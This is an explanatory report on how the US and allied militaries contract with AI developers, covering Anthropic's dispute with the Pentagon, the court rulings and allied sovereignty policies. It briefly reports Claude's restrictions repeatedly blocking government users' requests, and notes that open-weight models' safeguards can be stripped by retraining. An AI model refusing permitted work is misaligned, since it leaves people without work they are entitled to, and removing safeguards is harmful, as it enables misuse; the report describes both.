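# How American and allied militaries work with AI developers, and whether the differences change the risks

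## The American pattern and what it is compared with

Armed forces now use general-purpose AI models to summarise intelligence, draft plans, write software and help pick targets. Hardly any defence ministry trains such a model itself. Most use models from a frontier AI developer ("developer" for short), a company that trains its own large general-purpose models. The United States buys from several large private developers through contracts. Its treaty allies, including France, Britain, Canada, Germany, Japan and South Korea, spend less on such purchases, put more weight on national control, and often promote or part-own a domestic developer. Ukraine and the United Arab Emirates, close partners without an American treaty guarantee, have their own arrangements.

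The comparison matters because of two dangers. The first is misuse, meaning military or security use that breaks the law or escapes accountability, such as unlawful targeting or mass surveillance of citizens. The second is arms racing, in which states speed up military AI or loosen its safeguards because they fear a rival will get ahead.

Where a model runs affects how far its developer can monitor and control it. An ordinary customer sends requests to the developer's servers, so the developer can monitor the service, change it or cut it off. In an on-premise deployment, the model runs on computers the customer controls. If those computers are also air-gapped, meaning physically or logically isolated from outside networks, the developer cannot reach the model. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Anyone can then download,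 run and alter such an open-weight model.

The American customer is the US Department of Defense, or the Pentagon. President Trump rebranded it the Department of War by executive order in September 2025, but officially changing the name requires an act of Congress, and both names appear in documents from 2026.

### The July 2025 contracts

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon announced that it had chosen Google, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to help it adopt advanced AI. Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI* that each company received a contract worth up to $200 million. That figure is a ceiling, and the government can end up spending far less. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) counted more than $5.8 billion earmarked in one fiscal year for the defence work of nine AI firms, with much higher contract ceilings. That total covers all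 the firms' work for the department, so it does not show the price of language models.

Officials said little in 2025 about what the four companies would build. Most of the detail comes from The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), which draws on more than 400 pages of contract documents. It obtained them through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit, and the government had heavily redacted many of them.

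Under the contracts, the companies agreed to build prototypes that would give the armed forces an advantage or improve their decisions. The applications included warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. The prototypes later became the basis of the AI tools on the Pentagon's classified networks.

The companies also agreed to do much that has little to do with selling software. All four contracts provide for a two-way exchange of information. The companies give the Pentagon access to their best models, brief it on how those models perform and where they expect the technology to go, forecast the risks of their coming models, and comment on the Pentagon's AI strategy. In return, they may receive test datasets for military tasks, briefings on missions and threats, and the department's plans for adopting AI. Their engineers and policy staff join the Pentagon in tabletop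 exercises, where participants talk through simulated crises. Google also agreed to report on how adversaries use AI and to lead seminars on responsible use. Under an amendment of February 2026, OpenAI places engineers with the military, and they can be sent as far forward as the combatant commands that run American operations.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that a company forecasting the dangers of its own products has a conflict of interest, and that independent assessors should do this work instead. Sophia Goodfriend, a research fellow at Cambridge, pointed out that the companies had agreed to work on "autonomous systems" long before some of them announced red lines on autonomous weapons, and she doubted that the red lines meant much. The papers support her view of how closely the companies and the military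 work together. They are weaker evidence about the red lines, because the phrase she quoted comes from a general passage in all four contracts that also covers refining models for intelligence analysis and cybersecurity. The redactions also hide most of what anyone went on to build.

### The two uses Anthropic would not allow

The best account of the quarrel between Anthropic and the Pentagon is Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), which sets out the facts that neither side disputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's model, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through other contractors' platforms.

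A developer's usage policy sets out what customers may do with its models. Anthropic's policy for the Pentagon was looser than its commercial one and permitted the analysis of foreign intelligence, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations. It ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Both bans were promises in a contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. It could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model after handing it over. While the bans were in force, the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and then the July 2025 award.

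In the autumn of 2025 the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI portal for its staff. The Pentagon now insisted on an "all lawful purposes" clause (also written "all lawful uses" or "any lawful use"), which lets the military use a model for anything the law allows, whatever the developer's usage policy says. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought Claude was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare, given the possible consequences of a mistake. He also thought the law on surveillance was inadequate, because Congress and the courts had shaped it before AI could piece together so much about so many people. If he was right about the law, a promise to stay within it would protect Americans less than it appears to.

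The Pentagon objected to a supplier having any say in how the military used its AI. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to write "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the department's technology policy, also had a practical complaint. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a December meeting that officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its bans. He was also troubled that, during a military operation abroad, an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude. Press reports in the court file identify the operation as the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January, and the contractor as Palantir, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a small news site's account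 of the later appeal ruling. Michael wrote that the question made him doubt whether the software would keep working. Anthropic attributed the incident to a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to the use.

Hegseth and Amodei met on 24 February. According to the undisputed account in Judge Lin's order, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's worries understandable. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause, or he would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and everyone affiliated with the department. He also raised the possibility of instead declaring Anthropic essential to national security under the Defense Production Act and compelling it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February and again offered to help the Pentagon move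 to another supplier.

The government retaliated on social media the next afternoon. Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave heavy users such as the Pentagon six months to do so. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred any company that does business with the military from doing any business with Anthropic. The two sides kept negotiating anyway. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal papers, Michael told Amodei in an email about the latest draft contract that they were "very close here".

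### Two designations under two laws

A supply-chain risk designation is an official finding that a supplier endangers national security, and it bars the supplier from covered defence work. Hegseth issued two against Anthropic on 3 March. One was made under Section 3252 of Title 10 of the US Code, which grew out of concern in Congress in 2010 that foreign powers might tamper with military computer systems. The other was made under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (the 2018 Act). The two laws define the risk in different words, and challenges under them go to different courts. Anthropic won its challenge under Section 3252 and lost the one under the 2018 Act.

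Anthropic filed both challenges on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Lin suspended the measures before her on 26 March. In Washington, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, declined on 8 April to suspend the designation under the 2018 Act. Its judges weighed one company's potential financial losses against having courts manage how the Pentagon obtains vital AI during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology, reported that, as a result, contractors could not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon but could use it elsewhere, and other agencies could continue buying it.

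In her final ruling on 27 August 2026, Judge Lin struck down the Section 3252 designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage a system, maliciously add unwanted functions or otherwise subvert it, and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description. The government's evidence was a four-page memorandum that Michael wrote one business day after Hegseth announced the outcome. In it, Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war. Anthropic showed that it did not have the access to do this, and the government's lawyers then argued instead that a future version might arrive already "poisoned". They conceded that Claude itself was no riskier than any other "black box" model, one whose inner workings nobody can fully inspect.

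On the remaining question, trust, Michael's memorandum hurt the government's case. He had written that the risk grew because Anthropic was using the negotiations for publicity and becoming more hostile through the press. Lin concluded that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its speech, and had denied it a hearing beforehand. The government answered that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused the clause without speaking publicly. Lin did not believe this, noting that the same restrictions had been in place for two years and nobody had raised a supply-chain risk until the argument became public. She also found it hard to reconcile fear of sabotage with Michael's friendly email, or with the government's talks that spring about using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model, for cyber defence. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

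On 25 September, a panel of the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation under the 2018 Act by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. They read the Act as covering the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function, without requiring an enemy or a bad motive. Bot Mutiny quotes them as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." They rejected the argument that Anthropic had no remote switch, saying that it shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version and that the Pentagon cannot keep using an old version for ever. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* that the judges also pointed to Claude's built-in restrictions, which had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. One such case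 in the San Francisco file involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

The majority's other reasons amounted to deference. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of over-constrained models shutting down and wrecking a military operation. He left the balancing of such risks to the president and the secretary. The majority also found that the Pentagon did not have to look for milder measures contractor by contractor, and that skipping advance notice did no harm, because Anthropic saw the supporting papers on 19 March, replied to them and still failed to change Hegseth's mind. On free speech, the majority accepted that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but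 found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read "manipulate" alongside nearby terms in the statute, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", and concluded that it means deliberate and deceptive subversion. Anthropic had stated its restrictions openly and enforced them as any contractor might. She warned that, under the majority's reading, any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

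It is hard to see how the majority could answer her. Every developer shapes its model in training and replaces old versions with new ones. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was unpredictable and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both descriptions fit any large model on the market. Anthropic's refusal of the clause and the distrust that followed set it apart, so the ruling gives the Pentagon strong leverage over any supplier that wants to keep a restriction.

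The two courts conflict less than the results suggest. The D.C. judges said they had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower wording of Section 3252. They disagreed with her about motive, and each account explains part of what happened. The Pentagon demanded the clause months before the dispute reached the newspapers, which suggests that Anthropic's refusal alone would have ended the purchases. But the refusal does not explain why Hegseth tried to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, or why he and Trump wrote about the company as they did.

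Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, and that an American company now gets less procedural protection than an alleged foreign terrorist organisation (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably take the case. He bases his forecast on only three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings that had sided with the executive. The parties have not settled. In California, the government's appeal against Lin's interim order of March had been on hold, by agreement, until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

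### From one supplier to several

Without waiting for the courts, the Pentagon quickly reached agreements with OpenAI, Google and xAI to use their models on classified networks. OpenAI's is dated 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced a wider set of agreements for those networks with seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Nvidia, SpaceX (by then the owner of xAI) and Reflection, a startup that makes open models. DW noted that Anthropic was not on the list. The Pentagon did not disclose what it would pay, and an official told reporters that some of the seven had not yet signed formal contracts, according to the Miami Herald.

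Removing Claude took longer. In March, after Hegseth's announcement, US Central Command was still using it in the bombardment of Iran, including to identify targets, the Wall Street Journal reported. Michael told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved by 10 September, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of that month. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports his admission that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on one model, regardless of the dispute, because the lead in AI changes so often. For unclassified work, GenAI.mil had opened in December 2025 with only Google's Gemini, for a potential three million users. ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026, according to *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026). The dispute had ended the plan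 to add Claude.

Some of the new suppliers have terms that look much like the ones Anthropic lost its business over. OpenAI says its agreement rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. A person familiar with one company's May agreement told The Commercial Dispatch that it calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts with some autonomy, and for respect for constitutional rights. Outsiders cannot judge how firmly such terms bind the Pentagon. The government blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of the February amendment to OpenAI's contract.

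In June, Trump also issued a memorandum that applies to suppliers in general. It bars them from disabling, degrading or modifying a model the armed forces depend on without the government's prior approval (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). A week after Lin's ruling, a senior Pentagon official reaffirmed the Anthropic blacklist following remarks by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Curi (2026), in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, took this as a sign of disagreement within the administration.

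In the American pattern, several private suppliers bargain with one very large customer. A developer can refuse the customer's terms, as Anthropic did, but Anthropic expected the full set of measures to cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026 alone. Its refusal did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI for either of the two uses, since rivals were ready to step in. But it led to lawsuits. Without them, the emails, the memorandum and the government's shifting reasons would have stayed private, and no judge would have tested them.

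### The allied developers

Governments outside the United States often say they want sovereign AI, meaning AI that a state can run and govern without another state's permission. For some, this requires a model trained at home on domestic computers, while others accept a foreign model on domestic servers. Many back a national champion, a domestic company that the government promotes, funds or part-owns for strategic reasons. They commonly buy from these companies through framework agreements, which set the terms for public bodies' later orders without committing the full sum.

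Constantin argues that a fight like Anthropic's could not happen in the same way in Europe. The European Union's AI Act does not cover systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so a European developer that refused a military use could rely only on its contract. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic's two bans also rested on a contract and had no American regulator behind them. Anthropic could challenge the punishment in court.

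The allied companies are a mixed group. Helsing is often covered alongside Mistral, but it builds military systems rather than general-purpose models, so it is closer to an arms manufacturer than to OpenAI. A state that backs a developer is not always its customer, and when it is, the buyer may be a civilian ministry.

| Developer | Home | What it builds | Main state customer or backer |
|---|---|---|---|
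| Mistral | France | General-purpose models, many with open weights | French armed forces, through a framework agreement |
| Helsing | Germany | Military software and drones | Armed forces of Germany and Ukraine |
| Cohere | Canada | Language models for companies and governments | Canadian federal government, which also helped pay for its computing |
| Aleph Alpha | Germany | Language models and software for public administration | German federal and state authorities |
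| Preferred Networks, Sakana AI | Japan | Models suited to Japanese users | Economy ministry, which subsidises computing for training |
| LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage | South Korea | General-purpose models | Science ministry, through a competition to build a national model |
| Technology Innovation Institute, G42 | United Arab Emirates | Open-weight Falcon models (the institute); models and data centres (G42) | Abu Dhabi's government, which owns the institute; state investors hold part of G42 |

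## Three views on whether the allied pattern is safer

Ministers in France, Canada and Britain, and the heads of the companies they promote, fear that a foreign supplier or its government will cut off a model their forces need. Their critics worry more about what their own government might do with a model that no supplier can withdraw. A third group doubts that the allied pattern differs enough from the American one to settle which is safer.

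### The case for national control

The case begins with the risk of depending on someone else's AI. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, argues that a government that rents a model has given up control of it, because the developer decides when to change the model and whether to keep supplying it. He told Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, that "centralized dependence on a single entity is a structural risk". Earlier that month, for example, an American export order had led Anthropic to shut off two new models worldwide. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral, had already applied the argument to the military. According to Guava News' *Mistral CEO* (2026), a summary of a Politico report, he told policymakers in Brussels that without AI in your systems "you actually don't have an army", and that foreign adversaries could turn off systems that depend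 on someone else's AI.

Marc De Vos, a law professor at Ghent University, drew the same lesson from Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. He told Ball (2026), in *Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute Reverberates in European Capitals*, that a government outside the United States must either control its own technology or depend on both the American government and American companies.

Supporters also argue that the state, rather than the supplier, should decide how soldiers use a model. AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026) quotes Mensch as saying that choices about deployment and usage "are not our business", and that a defence ministry has much more legitimacy to make them than a supplier. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, a report for the Hudson Institute, Tsiporah Fried argues that terms such as "human in the loop" are vague, and that democracies normally leave legislatures,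 courts and military authorities to settle what they mean. If every supplier enforced its own reading, an operation could comply with one company's policy and break another's, and commanders might discover this during a crisis. Fried also argues that once armed forces rely on a model, a company that can withdraw it has something close to a veto over the state.

Fried uses the argument to explain why the Pentagon reacted as it did to Anthropic. It supports any elected government over any supplier, so it gives no reason to prefer the allied pattern to the American one. In the allied pattern, the supplier is also under the same government as the army. A French minister answers to the French parliament, unlike the American president or Anthropic's executives. This is an advantage for people outside the United States. The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Europe's AI Blind Spot* (2026) is mostly critical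 of Europe's arrangements, but it points out that American law expressly allows AI surveillance of foreigners abroad, and that Anthropic's contract would not have prevented it.

Formal control gives a state little power if it cannot run the model. Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, complains that governments often treat sovereignty as branding, and he proposes three tests. The customer should be able to adapt the model and decide when to update it. The computers should be in the country and inaccessible to outside companies. The customer should also be able to move the same system to other computers and keep it running if an outside service shuts down.

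France also wants the expertise inside its armed forces ministry. In June 2026 Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, declared defence AI an essential security interest, on the same level as nuclear deterrence, intelligence and cryptography. The ministry aims to master the design and operation of its systems and to control the dependencies it accepts, according to its press release announcing the decision, *Intelligence artificielle* (2026). Bertrand Rondepierre, who heads the ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, said in an interview with the ministry that this takes people who know how to develop the technology, so that the ministry does not rely solely on manufacturers. Such people could also check what a supplier tells them. But Vautrin's decision also allows exceptional purchasing procedures, which can cut delays from months to weeks and may leave less time for scrutiny.

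The last part of the case is that these programmes are modest. Kendall (2026), in *Rebuilding Britain for the new world*, a speech she gave as technology secretary in Keir Starmer's government, described British AI sovereignty as "reducing over dependencies and increasing resilience", and rejected isolationism. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, offers "AI for all" as his guiding principle. Such statements make it easy to conclude that small allied programmes threaten nobody and so do not contribute to an arms race.

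This is the weakest premise. A programme intended for defence can still alarm a neighbour, and statements by the premise's natural supporters undermine it. Kendall called AI an engine of "hard power" and said that countries that harness it will build far more powerful militaries. Mensch compares AI to nuclear weapons. RTÉ's *Mistral CEO rejects Pope Leo's AI criticism* reports that when Pope Leo criticised the military use of AI, Mensch answered that Europe needed its own tools to deter rivals.

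Mensch and Gomez also sell the remedy they recommend, which is a reason to check their claims about foreign suppliers, though the June cut-off gave them a real example. The larger gap in the argument is that national control settles only who makes the decisions. It prevents misuse if someone can restrain the government making them, which the critics doubt.

### The case that checks disappear

The Böll Foundation, a think tank affiliated with the German Greens, observes that Anthropic's contract was one of the few limits on how the American military could deploy Claude. The EU's AI Act would not have added another, because it exempts military uses. Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, told Ball that neither the EU nor international bodies necessarily have a robust set of rules for defence. Chatham House's *Anthropic’s feud with the Pentagon reveals the limits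 of AI governance* (2026) says that companies and officials are deciding in contract negotiations whether AI may kill without human oversight, while the international agreements on AI are voluntary.

If contracts are the main limit, the terms suppliers ask for matter, and Mistral asks for very little. Mensch accepts that the company is responsible for choosing its customers. But AFP reports that he guarantees them "total sovereignty over weapons operation" and calls people who would tell soldiers what they may do "ideologues". Mistral therefore does not propose to limit what customers do once it has accepted them. This has much the same effect as the "all lawful purposes" clause that the Pentagon had to demand, though Mistral offers it voluntarily.

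"Lawful" may not be a sufficient standard. Tsvetelina van Benthem, who lectures in international law at Oxford, told Ball that it is hard for anyone to say what lawful use of such systems means, and that no court or other forum could in practice hold the United States to account for choosing an unreliable one. Companies are easier to hold to account. A developer might escape liability for a particular strike and still be liable for building a system that cannot comply with the law. If she is right, Mistral may have to concern itself with how its systems are deployed.

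Critics have more reason to worry when a supplier hands over its model. Gomez told Nolan that Cohere installs its models on customers' own computers, including air-gapped ones, where it has no remote access and cannot revoke the service. He presents this as a selling point, but it also means a supplier can do nothing about the copy the army already has if it learns of unlawful targeting. Anthropic was in nearly the same position with the Pentagon, though it could still refuse new terms and withhold new versions. The critics' argument is therefore stronger against suppliers that promise not to object than against on-premise deployment itself.

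A state that promotes or part-owns its supplier must also police a company it wants to succeed. In Canada one minister has both jobs. At a single hearing in April 2026, recorded in the Senate of Canada's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Solomon promised to help Canadian companies grow by "championing our champions". He also described the privacy law he was preparing and the inspection of OpenAI's safety systems that he had ordered from the Canadian AI Safety Institute. He told senators that he would not rely on self-regulation alone, but the Canadian code of conduct that Cohere has signed is voluntary. None of this shows that he would go easy on Cohere, but a minister has less to lose by embarrassing a foreign company than a national champion.

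Open weights raise a different problem because neither the developer nor the state controls the model after its release. The Centre for Future Generations' *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystem Strategy* argues that nobody can recall released weights. Copies spread across mirror sites and file-sharing networks. Users can remove a model's safeguards by retraining it, which takes little money or expertise, and thousands of versions without safeguards already circulate. Licence terms offer little protection. Meta's licence prohibited military uses, but people allegedly used its models for military purposes anyway.

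The centre does not want Europe to give up open weights. It says they let Europeans host, audit and modify models without a foreign provider, and proposes that developers should have to demonstrate a model's safety before publishing it. Its examples of misuse mostly involve criminals and spies, so its argument applies more to strangers' use of a published model than to use by the army that bought it. A model that a developer installs privately for a ministry is not an open-weight model.

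One objection to the critics is that companies make poor guardians, since nobody elected Amodei or Mensch. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded at the Vatican that developers alone cannot set the ethical limits of their systems, because competition and money shape what they build, Fried reports. The Heinrich Böll Foundation agrees, and expects companies to maintain protections only while it suits them. It wants the EU to review the military exemption and consider oversight throughout a system's life, including any move from military to civilian use. Ingvild Bode, who directs the Center for War Studies at the University of Southern Denmark, told Ball that regulating civilian and military AI separately is probably futile, because the same companies build both. These critics prefer public rules to corporate vetoes, but they object that the allied pattern gives up a weak private check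 before those rules are in place.

### The case that the contrast is overstated

Both arguments assume that allied states have taken control. Gomez concedes that most countries will never own every part of an AI system, from the chips to the model, and will need partners for the rest. The United States and China hold 90% of the world's computing power, according to figures from the research group Epoch AI that Nolan cites. Even public money for a national champion can end up abroad. Michael Cooper, a Conservative member of Canada's parliament, complained that Cohere had passed $240 million of public money for a data centre to CoreWeave, a New Jersey company, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. Solomon defended the investment.

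Officials also use the word "sovereign" broadly. Solomon praised Cohere's April 2026 agreement to acquire Aleph Alpha, and The Wire Report's *‘It fits our sovereignty’* (2026) takes its title from his praise. For Germany, the same deal puts a domestic supplier under a Canadian company's name and chief executive. On the day Solomon told senators that AI must be sovereign, he had spent part of the morning talking to Anthropic's leaders about Mythos, its model for finding security flaws. Koetsier reports in *Canada Declares Digital Independence, But ‘Sovereignty Is Not Solitude’* that Solomon told a conference in Vancouver that "sovereignty is not solitude." Kendall likewise promised that greater control would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States.

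Money and companies cross the Atlantic in both directions. The German Marshall Fund's *Guidelines for Advancing Transatlantic Defense Tech Collaboration* (2026) puts investment in European defence technology companies at nearly $9 billion in 2025, with more than a third of it from American investors. The five leading American defence startups have formed 17 partnerships in Europe, and their five European counterparts have formed 17 in the United States. The paper suggests that the two industries may be more entangled than politicians realise. That is probably true of drones and satellites, which many of these firms make, but the figures are weaker evidence about general-purpose AI models, where Europe has far fewer companies and the contracts are newer.

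Sceptics can also argue that the American and allied patterns are converging. Mistral's promise not to interfere gives French commanders roughly what the Pentagon wanted from Anthropic. Vautrin hopes that faster purchasing will bring in startups, and Pentagon officials hope the same of their own reforms. The American government has also begun to treat private developers as strategic assets. Fried cites a June 2026 executive order that requires them to give the government access to their newest models before release. This is far short of state ownership, but it goes beyond buying what the market offers.

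On the use of AI in war, however, the German Marshall Fund paper provides evidence against the sceptics' view. The United States, Israel and Ukraine use AI across military operations, including targeting, while America's European allies have generally been more restrained. The US government has also moved away from a 2024 blueprint for responsible military AI that 60 countries endorsed.

Simon Grimm's concern in *Getting frontier access* is capability. He finds no public record of any European military or security agency using the most advanced models in its operations, and he thinks that settling for weaker European models for the sake of sovereignty will soon be untenable. A slightly worse model may be good enough for emails, he argues, but in war and hacking a small, lasting advantage eventually decides the outcome. By his comparison, Mistral's Medium 3.5 performs worse than OpenAI's GPT-5.4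 nano and costs fourteen times as much. Alex Karp, who runs the American military software company Palantir and, like Mensch, has a commercial interest in the debate, similarly warns that excluding foreign providers can create an illusion of sovereignty while making armies less effective.

Grimm wants European AI security institutes, the government bodies that study and test advanced models, to negotiate for air-gapped computers in their own countries running the same models that the American government uses. He compares this to Trident, under which Britain controls its own nuclear weapons but needs the United States to maintain them. The comparison is apt, but it also shows the plan's weakness, which is that allies would still depend on the United States. An air gap would protect an ally from a sudden shutdown, but the United States could still withhold the next version, and Grimm accepts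 that the models would need frequent updates. His plan would narrow the difference between the two patterns, though his account of the present implies that the difference is still large, at least in what the armed forces can do.

Grimm and Mensch disagree about Mythos. Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry in May that the army should not let Mythos scan its code, because the resulting dependency would be almost impossible to reverse. The Decoder's *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France against letting Anthropic's Mythos scan military* also reports his claim that Mistral's own models could find the same flaws. If so, France loses little by refusing. If Grimm is right about the gap in ability, refusing leaves flaws that an attacker with a better model could find. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale, a French deputy wrote that a tool that finds flaws early protects citizens,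 but that letting a company under American law search sensitive systems may show it where the country is vulnerable.

Several writers therefore treat sovereignty as more than a yes-or-no question. The German Marshall Fund paper separates political, industrial, data, operational and procurement sovereignty, and advises governments to decide which kinds they must protect fully and which they can share. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) recommends that Britain build the national strengths and alliances that give a middle power leverage. *How Nuclear Deterrence Can Inform Europe's AI Strategy* (Ward-Jackson and McBride, 2026) argues that Europe should aim for "AI latency". The term is adapted from nuclear strategy, where a latent power could build a bomb but has not.

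### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about money. Supporters of national control see small budgets as a sign of limited aims, and state investment as a way to keep a supplier at home. Critics expect a government with a stake in a company to be slow to discipline it. Sceptics care more about how much of the money goes on to American firms. This bears on real independence, meaning whether and for how long an allied force could keep working if Washington or an American company withdrew its technology.

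Supporters and critics disagree most sharply about control after delivery. Supporters stress that a supplier that cannot reach its model cannot sabotage the army using it, while critics stress that the supplier cannot stop that army either. If national law and military procedure bind commanders, the supplier's inability to intervene matters little. European restraint in targeting might be evidence that such rules work, or it might show only that European forces do not yet have the tools.

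Staff and public opinion could provide another check. AFP mentions protests by Google DeepMind employees against sales of their technology to Israeli and American forces. Workers can press a company to refuse a contract or a use, but they have less to ask for if the company has already disclaimed any say over how its technology is used. Supporters would answer that voters can restrain a ministry, but that works only if voters know what it is doing and care enough to object.

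The remaining disagreement is over what happens as more states back their own developers. Gomez thinks a wider choice of suppliers makes every democracy less vulnerable to a single failure. Schwarz told Ball that European governments might respond to the Anthropic dispute in two ways, possibly at once. They might work harder on common rules, and they might all invest in models for defence, probably American ones, "because nobody wants to fall behind."

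## How much allied governments spend, and whether they buy or invest

Allied governments spend less on military AI than the United States does, but the size of the gap depends on what one counts. For the fiscal year that ended in September 2026, the Pentagon asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems, which had never had their own budget line before. France put €130 million (about $150 million) into defence AI in 2024, according to Army Recognition's *France Deploys Mistral AI Across Military to Accelerate Operational Decision-Making*, so the Pentagon's request was about ninety times as large.

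Most of the American money, however, was for machines. Uncrewed aircraft alone made up $9.4 billion of the request, while the software that lets such machines steer themselves and work together made up about $1.2 billion. The software sum is only eight times the French figure, slightly less than the ratio between the two economies. This count is too narrow because it leaves out the Pentagon's language models and much of its intelligence software. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists found $5.8 billion earmarked for nine AI firms in one year, almost forty times the French budget, but that sum covers everything those firms do for the Pentagon.

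The French figure also has problems. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that France will double its AI budget before its 2024–2030 military spending law expires, and that the budget will then reach $2.3 billion. Twice $150 million is $300 million, so $2.3 billion makes sense only as a total for all seven years. Even that total looks high, since a steady rise from $150 million to $300 million would add up to about $1.6 billion. But the AI budget cannot be all that France spends on military AI. La Lettre's *Patrice Caine joue son va-tout pour capter les milliards du programme anti-Palantir* (2026) puts the cost of a single project, the Arcadia command system, in the billions of euros, which could use up the whole seven-year allocation.

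France also seems to spend a smaller share of its military budget on AI. If the $2.3 billion figure is right, AI accounts for about 0.5% of the $480 billion that the law provides for the military. The Pentagon's $13.4 billion was about 1.4% of its request for the year, but that includes drones and other vehicles. Without them, the American share would be well below the French one.

The other allies mostly announce programmes, which are harder to compare. Britain promised in June 2025 to spend more than £1 billion on a "digital targeting web" that connects sensors, commanders and weapons. In February 2026 the German parliament's budget committee approved about €540 million for attack drones from two German startups, Helsing and Stark. Japan's defence budget for fiscal 2026 includes about ¥100 billion for a coastal defence system of uncrewed aircraft and vessels. AI is part of each programme,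 but nobody outside the ministries can say how large a part. The big AI announcements in Canada and South Korea have been civilian.

The European Union also funds military AI. In April 2026 the European Commission announced €1.07 billion for 57 projects under the European Defence Fund, according to the law firm CMS. The projects include AI agents for cyber defence and a swarm of ten drones, but the total covers defence research of every kind, not just AI.

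The table lists four kinds of money separately and converts them at recent exchange rates. A dash means there is no comparable figure, not that the government spends nothing.

| Government | Military contracts | Military budgets | State equity | General AI subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Ceiling of $200 million for each of four developers | $13.4 billion requested for autonomy, fiscal 2026 | $8.9 billion in Intel, $1 billion in a missile maker | – |
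| France | Ceiling of $58 million for Airbus; Mistral's undisclosed | $150 million for AI, 2024 | Minority stake in Mistral, size undisclosed | – |
| Britain | – | More than $1.3 billion for the targeting web, over several years | Fund of up to $670 million for British AI companies | – |
| Germany | $630 million for the first attack drones | – | – | – |
| Canada | Undisclosed, for navy maintenance | – | Up to $1.14 billion in Cohere | $170 million towards Cohere's computing |
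| Japan | – | $640 million for uncrewed coastal defence, fiscal 2026 | – | $2.5 billion for domestic models and related work, fiscal 2026 |
| South Korea | – | – | – | $380 million for a competition to build a national model |

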